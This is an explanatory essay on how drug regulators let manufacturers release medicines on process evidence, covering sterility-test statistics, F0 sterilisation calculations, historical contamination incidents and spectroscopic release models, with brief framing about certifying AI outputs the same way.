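# Releasing medicines on process evidence instead of product tests, and whether AI outputs could be certified the same way

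## Testing the product, validating the process and releasing the batch

Drug manufacturers normally test samples of a finished medicine before they sell it. For some medicines, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) let a company leave out some of those tests if it has shown that its production process works and has records showing that the process ran within set limits. Infusion fluids are the oldest example. A company that has steam-sterilised a load of sealed containers may be able to sell them on the basis of the recorded temperature, pressure and time, without testing any of them for bacterial growth.

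Releasing medicines on process evidence raises the question of when evidence about how a manufacturer made something may replace a test of the thing itself. The same question could arise for the outputs of artificial intelligence. If an AI system wrote prescriptions or decided claims for welfare benefits, a qualified person could check and sign each one. Alternatively, a regulator could approve the system together with its data sources and checks, and then accept evidence that it ran as approved. Whether drug regulation offers a precedent for the second approach depends on exactly what regulators have allowed companies to skip.

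### One batch of tablets

A batch is a defined quantity of product from one run, which the manufacturer releases or rejects as a whole. To make a batch of ordinary tablets, staff mix the drug with inactive ingredients, wet the powder so that it forms granules, dry the granules and press them into tablets. The company writes a specification beforehand. According to *Documentation and Records* (Patel and Chotai, 2011), a specification lists the requirements that a product must meet before sale, and the quality control department compares its test results with it.

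The specification is based on the product's critical quality attributes. FDA's *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009) is the American edition of a guideline from ICH, the body through which drug regulators and industry agree on common technical standards. It defines a critical quality attribute as a physical, chemical, biological or microbiological property that should stay within a limit, range or distribution to ensure the desired quality. For tablets, these properties usually concern purity, strength, stability and drug release.

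A critical process parameter is a process setting whose variation affects one of those attributes, so the manufacturer has to monitor or control it. Finding these settings takes work. In a dryer illustration from the same guideline, the amount of an unwanted breakdown product depends on the drying temperature and on how moist the granules were at the start, and a change in temperature affects wet granules differently from drier ones. An engineer who varied one setting at a time could easily miss this interaction. In another illustration, the granules must reach 1–2% moisture along a permitted path over several hours, because granules that stay too wet for too long can form impurities and granules that dry too fast can wear away.

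The company then draws up a control strategy, the planned set of controls that keeps the process producing acceptable tablets. It can cover the ingredients, the equipment's operating limits, measurements during production, the specification for the finished tablets, and how often staff check each of these. The process is in a state of control as long as those controls consistently give assurance of quality.

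Three acts now bear on whether this batch reaches a pharmacy, and it is easy to run them together.

One approach is to test the product. EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) describes end-product testing as running specific analytical procedures on a sample of defined size after all processing of the batch has finished. The results are direct evidence about the tablets in the sample, but conclusions about the rest of the batch are inferred from them. The sample has to be small because a laboratory destroys a tablet by dissolving it.

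Approval of the process comes earlier and concerns every batch the process will make. The manufacturer gathers evidence that the process works, and its quality unit, the department with authority to approve or reject, reviews it. The regulator assesses the process and its controls in the company's application to sell the medicine, and its inspectors visit the plant. None of them has yet seen the batch being released, so their approval cannot show that this batch is good.

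EMA calls batch release the final decision to put the product on the market, whichever kind of evidence the company has used. It involves an independent review of the batch's test results and manufacturing records against criteria fixed beforehand. In both Europe and the United States, a responsible person or unit makes this decision for each batch.

When a regulator lets process data replace a laboratory test, only the testing changes. Somebody still decides whether to release the batch, using the process data just as they would use test results. A draft of the ICH guideline used the term "real time release", but ICH changed it to "real time release testing" in the final version because the shorter term could be confused with batch release.

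### How a company validates a process

Process validation supports approval of the manufacturing process. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) defines it as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish scientific evidence that the process can consistently deliver a quality product. The agency divides the work into three stages.

During *process design*, developers learn which inputs matter and set the limits within which the process will run. They do much of this at laboratory or pilot scale, through planned experiments that vary several inputs together to reveal interactions like the one in the dryer. Computer simulations can help if developers understand where the model differs from the real plant. FDA does not generally expect a company to push the process until it fails, nor does it expect the company to know at this stage the full range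 of variation in commercial production.

In process qualification, the company first shows that its building, utilities and equipment perform properly, including during stoppages and restarts. It then makes batches at commercial scale, on the real equipment, with the staff who will normally run it. A protocol written in advance sets the operating conditions, the tests, the number of samples, the statistical methods and the criteria for success. The company should not exclude data without a documented scientific reason. The company must complete this stage successfully before it sells the product. FDA allows rare exceptions, for example for a drug in short supply or a radioactive drug that decays too quickly for the company to wait.

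*Continued process verification* lasts as long as the company makes the product. Staff collect data on incoming materials, material in process and finished product, and look for trends. FDA warns them against both overreacting to single events and failing to notice unintended variation. It also tells manufacturers that they will probably find sources of variation that nobody had detected before. If the company changes the process, it may have to return to design and qualification.

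This scheme includes a good deal of product testing. During qualification, the company samples more heavily than it will in routine production. It can reduce sampling to a statistically justified level only once it has enough data to estimate how much the process varies. The evidence that may later excuse the company from a test therefore includes many earlier tests on the same kind of product from the same process.

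FDA's first guideline on process validation, from 1987, called for documented evidence giving a high degree of assurance that a process "will consistently produce" a product meeting its specification. In BioPharm International's *Understanding Validation and Technical Transfer, Part I* (2018), R. Madsen objects to the later definition, which speaks of a process that is "capable of" delivering quality products. Madsen wants evidence that the process does deliver them, consistently and reproducibly. The objection is stronger against a company that treats validation as a one-time test than against the scheme FDA now describes, in which continued verification gathers evidence of what the process actually delivers.

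FDA also treats process validation as a legal requirement under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how companies must make and control medicines. US law deems a drug adulterated if the methods used to make it do not conform to GMP, so a tablet made by an unvalidated process could be illegal to sell even if it passed every laboratory test.

### Process data in place of a test

Once a company has validated its process, data from each run can replace some end-product tests. Real-time release testing (RTRT) means evaluating and ensuring quality from process data, typically a combination of measured material properties and process controls. Often the company measures a surrogate in place of the attribute of interest, having shown that the two are closely related. FDA gives the example of a tablet that falls apart quickly and contains a highly soluble drug, where disintegration time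 could replace a test of how fast the drug dissolves. To establish that each tablet contains the right dose, a company might combine tablet weights with near-infrared readings taken during production.

Parametric release is a form of RTRT in which a company releases a sterilised batch on recorded process data, such as temperature, pressure and time, without a sterility test. Unlike the near-infrared reading, which measures the material that patients will take, these data describe the conditions that the material went through. To conclude that the product is sterile, the company has to rely on what validation established about the effect of heat on microbes. Parametric release is the closer parallel for the argument about AI, because a log showing that an approved system ran as specified is also a record of conditions.

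The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), the part of the EU's GMP guide that governs both practices, sets minimum criteria for RTRT. Measurements during production should accurately predict the finished product's attributes, and the company needs scientific evidence for the combination of measurements it proposes. It must also communicate with the regulators before and during their assessment.

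A company may have permission to use real-time release testing (RTRT) for some attributes and laboratory tests for others. The product must still meet the full specification if tested. The European Commission has manufacturers enter "Complies if tested" on the batch certificate for any attribute controlled by RTRT. Manufacturers still test how well the medicine keeps over its shelf life.

Regulators do not let a company use an end-product test to rescue a batch whose process data fail or drift towards failure. The company has to investigate, and the release decision depends on what it finds. A bad reading is evidence about the whole batch, and a few good samples do little to contradict it. End-product testing can still be the fallback for equipment failure, which EMA expects the company's application to include. A broken instrument leaves the company short of information, which it can look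 for elsewhere.

### How regulators came to accept process evidence

Process validation grew out of incidents involving contaminated infusions. Patel and Chotai recount that in the Devonport incident of 1972 in Britain, operators changed how they ran an autoclave, a pressure vessel that sterilises with steam, and passed the change on only by word of mouth. Only some of the dextrose solution units in the same load came out sterile, and at least five people died.

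The American outbreak was larger. *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971), from the US public health agency CDC, reported 150 bloodstream infections and nine deaths at eight hospitals between October 1970 and 1 March 1971. All eight used infusion products from Abbott Laboratories, which made about 45% of the intravenous fluids sold in the country. FDA recalled Abbott's fluids on 22 March. Later estimates put the total at 2,000 to 8,000 infections.

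In a note added in 1997, CDC traced the cause to a new bottle cap. The natural rubber disc in the old cap happened to act against the two species of bacteria responsible, but the new cap's liner did not. Bacteria from the factory got into the caps as the bottles cooled after sterilisation, and survived there. End-product testing was little help because the sampling scheme then in force missed 98% of lots in which one bottle in a hundred was contaminated.

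People in the industry cite such episodes as the reason testing finished product is not enough, and the 98% figure supports them. But process evidence can also miss problems. In the Abbott case, autoclave records would not have revealed the contamination, because the bacteria entered the caps after heating. The company had changed a component without knowing that the old one was protecting patients. To allow parametric release, FDA now requires a validated container and closure as well as a validated sterilisation cycle.

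Two FDA compliance officials, Ted Byers and Bud Loftus, are usually credited with bringing validation to the industry in response to these failures. In June 1976 the agency proposed special manufacturing rules for large-volume injectable products. According to BioPharm International, these set out formal requirements for validating and monitoring critical processes such as sterilisation, but FDA never made them final. FDA did include a requirement to validate sterilisation in its general rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, which it published in September 1978 and brought into effect in March 1979.

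According to FDA's *Parametric Release of Parenteral Drug Products Terminally Sterilized by Moist Heat* (2012), the agency first approved parametric release, which allows a manufacturer to drop a test, in 1985, seven years after those rules. The approval was for certain large-volume injectables, the same class of product that had caused the outbreaks. FDA set out its policy in 1987, the year of its first general guideline on process validation, and revised the policy in 2012. It still covers only products that the manufacturer sterilises with moist heat in their final containers.

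RTRT gained wider acceptance through ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use. Its members include industry associations and regulators from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and other countries. ICH cannot bind manufacturers directly. Its expert groups draft guidelines by consensus, with opportunities for public comment. According to FDA, the regulators commit to implementing the guidelines. Each does so under its own system. FDA, for example, publishes ICH texts as guidance, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

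ICH agreed its guideline on pharmaceutical development, Q8, in November 2005. Its best-known line is that "quality cannot be tested into products". An annex agreed in 2008 explained more fully how a company that understands its process can move controls to earlier steps and reduce end-product testing. The European Commission then revised its Annex 17, with effect from 26 December 2018. The earlier version covered only parametric release of sterilised products, but the revision allows real-time release testing (RTRT) at any stage of manufacture, for any type of finished product or active substance. In 2022 ICH completed Q13, its guideline on continuous manufacturing, in which material flows through a production line without a break between steps.

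Regulators differ slightly in how much they claim for process evidence. In its reasons for the 2018 revision, the European Commission states that a suitable combination of process controls and timely checks on materials gives greater assurance than testing the finished product alone. In answers published by EMA and last revised in October 2024, the ICH says only that such a combination may give greater assurance, under specific circumstances. It adds that companies are not required to adopt RTRT and that the traditional approach, which relies more on end-product testing, remains fully acceptable.

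## Sterile medicines: why process data can replace the sterility test

Injections and infusion fluids have to be free of living microbes, and companies have traditionally checked this with a sterility test. A laboratory puts the contents of some finished units from the batch into a nutrient broth, and the batch passes if nothing grows. The wait lasts at least 14 days, according to *Parametric Release*, an American Pharmaceutical Review article by the FDA microbiologist who led the writing of the agency's 2010 guidance on the subject.

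Regulators have been willing to give up this test for some products largely because it is so poor at finding contamination.

### Twenty units from a batch

Suppose that 1% of the units in a large batch are contaminated and the laboratory picks 20 at random. Each has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and the batch would usually pass. More generally, if a fraction p of the units is contaminated, a sample of n units includes no contaminated units with probability (1 − p)^n.

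| Share of units contaminated | Chance that a 20-unit sample misses it | Units needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 99.998% | about 3 million |

By the same formula, a sample of two bottles would miss 98% of lots with one contaminated bottle in a hundred, the same failure rate CDC reported for the sampling scheme in force during the Abbott outbreak.

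Taking a bigger sample does not help much, because the laboratory uses up every unit it opens. DCVMN's *Example PQ for Autoclave* (2015), an example validation protocol from a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, specifies a maximum load of 3,060 vials. If three of those vials were contaminated, the laboratory would have to open nearly two thirds of the load for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

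Opening more units also produces more false alarms, since an analyst can contaminate a sample while handling it. If that happened with one unit in a thousand, a test of 3,000 units would reject 95% of sterile batches. American Pharmaceutical Review describes false positives as common even in the ordinary test, and each one triggers an investigation that delays the batch.

The table also assumes that the broth will grow any microbe in the unit, but a given broth suits only some microbes, as FDA notes in *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010). FDA and the European Commission both conclude that the test can be expected to find only major failures, which contaminate a large number of units. Sadowski and Langille, writing for the industry in *Parametric Release of Moist Heat Sterilized Products* (2022), call the test severely limited. Their case study of relying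 on it too heavily involves anthrax spores that a laboratory had irradiated.

Regulators commonly require that no more than one in a million units of a sterilised product be non-sterile. A company could never demonstrate that by sampling, as the bottom row of the table shows. The same arithmetic applies to any rare fault, including rare errors in an AI system's outputs.

### From a temperature record to a probability

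Heat gives companies another way to reach such small probabilities. At a constant temperature, steam kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving microbes in every minute. Microbiologists call this log-linear killing, because a graph of the survivors on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. The D-value is the number of minutes it takes to kill 90% of them. If a unit starts with N₀ organisms, the expected number still alive after t minutes is

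N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

If a bottle starts with 100 organisms and the D-value is one minute, ten are alive after one minute and one after two. After three minutes the formula gives 0.1, meaning that about one bottle in ten would still have a survivor. From then on, the result closely approximates the probability that a bottle is non-sterile.

Hotter steam kills microbes faster. The z-value is the rise in temperature that cuts the D-value to a tenth, and engineers conventionally take it to be 10 °C. They use 121.1 °C (250 °F) as the reference temperature. One minute at 111.1 °C then counts as a tenth of a minute at 121.1 °C, and one minute at 131.1 °C counts as ten minutes.

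This lets an engineer turn a whole temperature record into one number, called F₀. The US Pharmacopeia (USP) publishes the American book of drug standards, and USP's *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products* defines F₀ as the equivalent time in minutes at 121.1 °C, assuming a z-value of 10. If T is the temperature in the product at each moment,

F₀ = ∫ 10^((T − 121.1)/z) dt

A computer converts each short interval into the equivalent time at 121.1 °C and adds up the results. A product might spend five minutes at 111.1 °C while heating, seven at 121.1 °C, and five more at 111.1 °C while cooling. Its F₀ is 0.5 + 7 + 0.5, or 8 minutes.

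Suppose that each unit holds 100 organisms with a D-value of one minute at 121.1 °C. An F₀ of 8 minutes gives eight tenfold reductions, so the expected number of survivors per unit is 100 × 10^(−8), or one in a million. This is the sterility assurance level, the calculated probability that a single unit is still non-sterile. *Guidance on Parametric Release* (2001), from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), requires a company that does not use a standard pharmacopoeia cycle to give every unit an F₀ of at least 8 minutes and reach a sterility assurance level of one in a million or better.

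The result depends far more on how resistant the organisms are than on how many there are. With 10,000 organisms in each unit instead of 100, the same cycle would leave one unit in 10,000 non-sterile. With 100 organisms but a D-value of two minutes, the cycle would achieve only four tenfold reductions and leave one unit in a hundred non-sterile. Counting the organisms would not reveal this danger.

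Companies can add a safety margin by using more heat than they need. USP describes an "overkill" cycle as one with an F₀ of at least 12 minutes. Even if a unit held a million organisms with a D-value of one minute, the chance of one surviving this cycle would be one in a million. The company needs to know less about the organisms in its product, but the product has to withstand the extra heat. If the product would break down, the company can use a milder cycle and control much more closely which organisms, and how many, get into the containers beforehand.

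### What supports a figure nobody has observed

Nobody has observed the one-in-a-million figure directly, because that would require testing several million finished units in a laboratory that never accidentally contaminated one. Microbiologists measure how the number of surviving organisms falls over the first several tenfold reductions, then extend the line from there. If a few organisms were much tougher than the rest, the line would flatten out and the real probability would be higher than the calculated one.

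The best support comes from tests with bacterial spores, a dormant form that lets some bacteria survive heat that would kill them while growing. During validation, companies place biological indicators in the load, each typically carrying about a million spores of a strain known for its resistance. After the cycle, they incubate the indicators to see whether any spores survived. USP expects the kill measured this way to agree reasonably well with the F₀ calculated from the temperatures. The extrapolation has a margin because a cycle that kills a million resistant spores should do better against a few ordinary bacteria.

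Developers learn more by also testing cycles weaker than the one used in production. In the DCVMN protocol, the production cycle is 15 minutes at 121.1 °C, registered as giving an F₀ of at least 8. The company also runs a reduced cycle of ten minutes, with both the smallest and the largest load, and must show that this cycle still gives acceptable sterility assurance.

A cycle that is hot enough in one part of the chamber may be too cool in another. Engineers therefore put temperature probes throughout the load to find the places that heat most slowly. PIC/S expects the company to show that every unit receives the specified minimum, and to define exactly where the product sits on the carrier and where the carrier sits in the steriliser. The company has to repeat the work at least once a year and cover every combination of equipment, cycle and load within two years.

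The remaining quantity is N₀, the number of organisms at the start. The European Commission requires a company using parametric release to count the organisms in worst-case samples of filled units from each batch before sterilisation. The company must also identify any organisms it finds, to confirm that they do not form spores. It therefore still does laboratory work on samples of every batch, but it does so while there are organisms to count, which is much more informative than searching for survivors afterwards. PIC/S, however, allowed less frequent counts for a company with a good record, and USP sees little need for them in many overkill cycles.

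### When the thermometer is wrong

All of this assumes that the recorded temperature is the real one. *The use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids* (Selkon, Sisson and Ingham, 1979) shows that spores can survive when it is not. For 14 months, microbiologists at a hospital in Newcastle upon Tyne put bottles containing spores into every cycle of the hospital's four autoclaves, at the spots that earlier measurements had shown to be coolest. Spores survived in 56 of 1,027 cycles, and each time the staff eventually found something wrong with the cycle.

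In this direct comparison, the ordinary sterility test detected only one of those 56. One reason may be that there was often little to find. A half-sterilised bottle will pass if it had no bacteria in it to begin with, or if its bacteria were easy to kill.

The process data were also misleading. In the largest group of failures, 37 cycles, the temperature charts looked normal. The staff brought in a more accurate six-channel recorder, which also showed the autoclaves holding 115 °C for the required 30 minutes. They checked the spores and found nothing wrong with them. They then sent the recorder back to its manufacturer, who found that it was reading 2 °C too high, so the autoclaves had been reaching only 113 °C.

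Lowering the temperature of a 30-minute cycle from 115 °C to 113 °C reduces F₀ from about 7.4 minutes to about 4.6. With 100 organisms per bottle and a D-value of one minute, this raises the chance of a non-sterile bottle from about four in a million to about one in 440, yet every chart would still have shown a successful cycle.

The remaining failures had more ordinary causes. A timer started counting before the chamber was hot enough, and a valve stuck. In one case an operator ran one-litre bottles on a cycle meant for 600 ml bottles, which gave them four minutes too little to heat up. The chart for that run was normal for the smaller bottles, but Selkon and colleagues thought that someone who read it knowing the bottle size should have caught the mistake.

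*Failure of Sterilization Process Indicators* describes a similar mistake on another steriliser. Staff changed the steam pressure for a short cycle at 270 °F but left the temperature control at 250 °F. With a z-value of 10 °C, each minute at the lower setting has only about a thirteenth of the killing effect. The operator missed the mistake, and a supervisor found it later in a routine review of the charts.

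Selkon and colleagues proposed replacing the sterility test with spores placed in each load as indicators. The British manufacturing guide of the time stated that such indicators were not an adequate substitute for testing the finished product. Their results support replacing the test, but also give reason for caution about releasing fluids on temperature charts alone.

### The Devonport infusions

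The British government appointed a committee under the barrister C. M. Clothier to investigate the 1972 deaths at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth. An unwritten change to how the manufacturer, Evans Medical, ran an autoclave had played a part in the deaths. The sterility test missed the problem in a way that the table above does not allow for. According to the Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport Incident 50 Years On*, a fault in the autoclave meant that only the bottles on the top two shelves were properly sterilised. Staff took their test bottles from the top shelf, and the batch passed. Even testing every bottle on that shelf would not have shown whether the bottles below were sterile.

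The bottles carried evidence of the failure. Their aluminium caps went dull when they got hot enough, and the Science Museum notes that the cap on the contaminated bottle in its collection is still shiny. Nobody at the factory acted on this difference before the batch went out.

The bottles then sat for months. Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973), in *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, grew three of the organisms from the bottles in the same kind of fluid at room temperature. Some reached about ten million per millilitre in three weeks. The counts then fell slowly over 11 months to the levels found in contaminated bottles of the same age. At least four patients died of shock caused by bacterial toxins. A few surviving organisms on the day of release can be enough to kill someone later, so the standard concerns the chance that any survive.

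According to Hansard (1972), the record of debates in Parliament, the committee's main conclusion was that the people at Evans Medical were to blame for the disaster. Their faults included carelessness and bad management of staff and equipment. Patel and Chotai's summary of the inquiry adds that maintenance was inadequate, that staff did not understand the autoclave well enough, and that they regularly departed from the written production instructions, often to make up for equipment that was not working properly.

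Those departures matter for process evidence because validating a cycle is no use if operators run a different one. Temperature probes on the lower shelves would have revealed the fault at Devonport, but only if somebody had read them and been prepared to hold back the batch. Staff there had got used to working around faulty equipment, so neither can be taken for granted.

The scale of the failure never became clear. David Owen, a member of Parliament, said that Evans Medical had sent out 666 bottles from the affected part of the batch and that investigators had traced only 155. A third of those were contaminated. The minister, Keith Joseph, replied that patients had probably received the untraced bottles without ill effects. He also told the House that no workable inspection system could catch every error, so the country had to depend on the diligence of everyone involved.

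In *Quality Culture* (2019), from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, an inspector writes that despite progress in automation, nothing has replaced a skilled and dedicated workforce.

### What a company must do to drop the test

Regulators designed their conditions for parametric release to address failures like these. FDA must approve the arrangement before a company starts using it, and assesses how the company has dealt with each risk to sterility.

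The company must put a load monitor into every load. This is a physical, chemical or biological device that shows whether the load went through the sterilisation process. FDA wants the company to justify where it puts the monitors, using data from development and validation. American rules still require a laboratory test on each batch of a sterile product, and reading the monitor satisfies this requirement. A chemical monitor would have been useful in Newcastle, since it does not depend on the calibration of a thermometer. Independence is important when the monitor is itself a temperature probe, so PIC/S wants the instruments that confirm a cycle to be separate from the ones that control it.

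The company also sets minimum and maximum limits for loading patterns and for each critical process parameter, such as temperature and time, within the range it has validated. If the Newcastle hospital had been working to such limits, putting one-litre bottles through a cycle meant for smaller ones would have violated those limits.

Any change to the equipment, the load or the container can undermine the earlier validation. FDA will not let a company shorten the established minimum sterilisation time, but the company may lengthen the maximum if it shows that the product remains stable enough afterwards. The European Commission requires people qualified in sterility assurance to review any proposed change that might affect it. Before releasing a batch, the company must also assess deviations, maintenance and routine checks on the steriliser. PIC/S tells inspectors to question the assumption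 that a "like for like" spare part is equivalent to the one it replaces.

The European Commission requires at least two independent checks of the sterilisation record, either by two people or by one person and a validated computer system. A second check can catch errors like the wrong temperature setting, which the first reader missed and the second found.

As with other forms of real-time release testing, the company may not use a passed test to justify releasing a batch after a failed cycle. In the United States, the quality control unit must reject the load unless the approved application allows the company to reprocess it. For cycles that look unusual, PIC/S similarly lets the person responsible for release overturn a recommendation to release the product, but says they should not overturn a rejection.

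The Newcastle figures show why regulators insist on the rule even though some of the rejected units will be sterile. If one bottle in 440 were contaminated, a 20-bottle sterility test would pass the batch about 96% of the time. A company that let a passing test overrule a failed cycle would release nearly all batches contaminated at that rate.

Parametric release does not change the standard the product must meet. FDA has the company acknowledge that any unit would pass a sterility test if tested later, for example during an investigation after sale.

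### Why the container must already be sealed

Companies can use parametric release only for products that they sterilise in the final, closed container, a process called terminal sterilisation. The heat reaches everything the patient will receive, and if the seal holds, nothing can get in afterwards. The F₀ calculation therefore applies to the finished unit.

Many medicines cannot survive that treatment. Companies make these by aseptic filling, in which they sterilise the product and the container separately and then combine them in a very clean environment. Sterility then depends on keeping microbes out during filling, because no later step will kill one that gets in from, say, an operator's glove. A D-value describes how fast heat kills an organism, but there is no equivalent formula for how often people and equipment let one in.

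The nearest substitute is a media fill, in which the company runs a growth medium through the filling line in place of the medicine and counts the contaminated units. USP regards this as one of the few ways to estimate the risk in aseptic work. But a media fill still tests only a sample. If 10,000 units show no growth, the company can be 95% confident only that the contamination rate is below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times the limit for terminal sterilisation.

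The calculation holds only if the container stays sealed. In the Abbott outbreak, bacteria got into the bottle caps as they cooled. PIC/S now expects cooling water to be sterile before it touches the product, in case a container has briefly lost its seal. Glass can also crack. In 2010, three newborns died at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, after receiving contaminated intravenous nutrition. *Lesser-known or hidden reservoirs of infection and implications for adequate prevention strategies* reports that investigators traced the contamination to a hairline crack in a purchased bottle of amino acid solution. Neither a perfect temperature record nor a sterility test on 20 other bottles would have revealed the crack.

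The European Commission accepts process data in place of the sterility test for medicines sterilised by steam, dry heat or ionising radiation. The current edition of the USP chapter identifies radiation as the first method for which process controls replaced the test. FDA wrote its 2010 guidance for moist heat but is open to discussing other methods.

Ethylene oxide, a gas that kills microbes, is a harder case. Its effect depends on temperature, humidity, gas concentration and time, and on how easily the gas gets through the packaging and the load. USP considers parametric release possible in principle, but says companies do not use it widely because these factors can vary during a run. The European Commission does not include the gas on its list. Steam qualifies readily because temperature and time nearly determine the result, and microbiologists understand the relationship well. Tablet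 makers have no formula as general as F₀ and must build their own process models, which is one reason regulators still want measurements from each run.

### The last chance to catch a failure

PIC/S records the objection that the sterility test, however weak, is the last chance to catch a failure before the product leaves the factory, and that a regulator should think carefully before giving it up.

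The sterility test is most useful when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a worker takes a trolley of bottles to the packing area without sterilising them. The steriliser's temperature record would show no fault, because it covers only the bottles that went through. If all the unsterilised bottles contained bacteria that would grow in the test broth, a 20-unit test would catch the mistake 88% of the time if those bottles made up 10% of the batch, and 64% of the time if they made up 5%. PIC/S identifies this kind of mix-up as a gross failure that the sterility test may detect.

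An analyst who opens and handles a container during testing may also notice a leak or other fault that the other checks missed. PIC/S concedes that a company may lose this benefit when it stops testing.

But a company should be able to detect such failures more reliably by other means. To prevent mix-ups, PIC/S wants physical barriers that make it difficult to move a load to the next stage without putting it through the steriliser. It recommends sterilisers with a door at each end, along with fencing and one-way gates. The company must also count the units at each step, including as they enter the steriliser and as they leave it on the sterile side, and account for any difference. An indicator on each carrier, such as autoclave tape, shows whether it has been exposed to heat. If past sterility tests have found faults that nothing else caught, the company must introduce another test to compensate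 before it gets approval.

This seems right for failures that somebody has anticipated. A barrier and a count will find a missing trolley more dependably than testing 20 bottles from the whole batch. The objection keeps some force for unanticipated failures, because a sterility test can detect microbes even when nobody knows how they got in. Abbott's new bottle cap caused such a failure, but the tests did not save anyone. The sterility test is worth keeping as a last chance to catch these failures only if it has a reasonable prospect of doing so.

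A company could also release on process data and keep the sterility test as an extra check. It would still have the 14-day wait and the false alarms, and it might be tempted to treat a pass as reassurance about a doubtful cycle. PIC/S recognises that temptation remains even without the test. It tells inspectors to look closely at how unusual cycles were handled, because a company's wish to keep the advantages of parametric release may put pressure on the people who judge them.

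Regulators expect to see past test results before a company stops sterility testing. PIC/S thought a completely new product unlikely to qualify, because the case for stopping includes a run of satisfactory tests. FDA is somewhat more flexible and may accept results from a similar product, in a similar container, that the company has made at the same plant.

### Why few companies have taken it up

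Manufacturers of terminally sterilised products have been slow to replace the sterility test with process data, even though the scientific argument for doing so is strong. FDA's drug centre gave its first approval in 1985 and did not receive a second application until 1996. Nearly three decades after the first approval, American Pharmaceutical Review counted 12 firms with permission for one or more products. Only two had applied since FDA published its guidance in 2010, and one of those had succeeded.

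A company that releases a medicine on process data no longer has to store finished product for two weeks while it waits for a sterility test result, and it can respond faster to a shortage. In *Implementation Proves Parametric Release Possible*, Assini describes how Sanofi introduced the practice at its plant in Ridgefield, New Jersey, and attributes FDA's approval to the company's improved understanding of its process.

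American Pharmaceutical Review suggests that companies have trouble with two requirements, the load monitor and the production history. A former FDA employee writing for Lachman Consultants mentions another worry, that a company that adopts parametric release can no longer retest a batch after a failed cycle and sell it if it passes. The writer replies that a company with a well-understood cycle has better control than the sterility test ever gave it. Lachman has an interest in this claim because it sells advice on making the switch, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic, since the right to retest is worth money to a manufacturer mainly because the test is so easy to pass.

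## Tablets and continuous lines: why regulators still want measurements from each run

How much drug a tablet contains and how fast it dissolves depend on the powder as well as the settings of the press, so the settings alone do not determine them in the way that temperature and time determine whether microbes die. Two lots of powder can behave differently in the same equipment at the same settings because one has finer particles or has absorbed more moisture. A manufacturer that wants to skip laboratory tests on its tablets therefore has to measure the material during production.

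The main attraction is speed. *Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (Wahlich, 2021) reports that Janssen needed two weeks to produce a batch of its HIV medicine Prezista by conventional methods and one day on a continuous line. Much of the time saved is lost if the finished tablets then have to wait for laboratory tests.

### Measuring drug content with light

Companies typically use near-infrared spectroscopy to measure drug content during production. An instrument shines near-infrared light on the powder or tablet and records how much returns at each wavelength. Raman spectroscopy, the usual alternative, measures the small shifts in wavelength when molecules scatter laser light. Neither method destroys the sample, so a company can check far more material than it could with laboratory tests.

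The instrument records a spectrum, a curve of many values in which the effects of the drug, the other ingredients, moisture and particle size overlap. The company needs a model to estimate drug content from this curve. To build one, it makes calibration samples that contain different amounts of drug. It records a spectrum for each sample and also measures each with a reference method, often high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), in which a laboratory dissolves the sample and separates its ingredients. Software then finds the combination of wavelengths that best predicts the laboratory's results. Before relying on the model, the company compares its predictions with laboratory results for samples not used in the calibration.

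In *An examination of process models and model risk frameworks for pharmaceutical manufacturing*, O'Connor, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), who work for American and European regulators, suggest a high risk rating for a near-infrared model that replaces the laboratory test when a company releases tablets. They consider how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be, and such a model scores high on both.

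A calibration holds only for material that resembles the samples behind it. If a supplier starts grinding an ingredient more finely, the spectrum can shift even though the drug content has not changed. Some models therefore calculate a statistic called Hotelling's T², which measures how unusual a new reading is. The software breaks each spectrum down into a few independent patterns of variation and computes

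T² = Σ (tᵢ / sᵢ)²

where tᵢ is how far the new reading lies from the average on pattern i, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of that pattern among the calibration samples. A reading that is two standard deviations out on one pattern and one on another has a T² of 5. A high value warns that the model is dealing with unfamiliar material. It will not expose an error that leaves the spectrum looking ordinary, so O'Connor and colleagues also describe periodic comparisons with the reference method, with triggers for updating the model.

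A company can estimate the amount of drug in each tablet by measuring the concentration in the powder just before the press and then weighing the tablets. If the powder is 20% drug and a tablet weighs 250 mg, the tablet should contain 50 mg. This assumes that the ingredients do not separate between the point of measurement and the press. Measuring the finished tablet directly would avoid this assumption, but Wahlich cites researchers who thought that no available sensor could do this accurately in real time.

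### Attributes that are harder to predict

Wahlich considers dissolution the hardest attribute to predict. How fast a tablet releases its drug can depend on the size and density of the granules and on the tablet's strength, porosity and coating. One research group predicted dissolution for acetaminophen (paracetamol) tablets by combining near-infrared readings with a Weibull model, a formula for the share of drug dissolved by a given time. Another fed near-infrared and Raman readings into an artificial neural network to predict the behaviour of an extended-release tablet. A third used terahertz radiation to measure porosity, which correlated well with dissolution. Each company still has to establish the relationship for its own product, because a measurement that correlates with dissolution in one tablet may not in another.

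Current sensors are probably not sensitive enough to detect the small amounts of impurity that can form if the drug breaks down while a company makes tablets. If the company can show that the drug stays stable throughout, it can test the incoming drug for impurities and leave that test out of the tablet's release tests. Wahlich found it unclear whether regulators would accept the same approach for a drug that breaks down slightly but consistently.

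EMA's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023), the European edition of the international guideline, includes an example that combines RTRT with laboratory tests. The manufacturer confirms the drug's identity from a reading at the tablet press and determines drug content from that reading and the tablet weight. It still tests the coated tablets for dissolution, water content and microbes.

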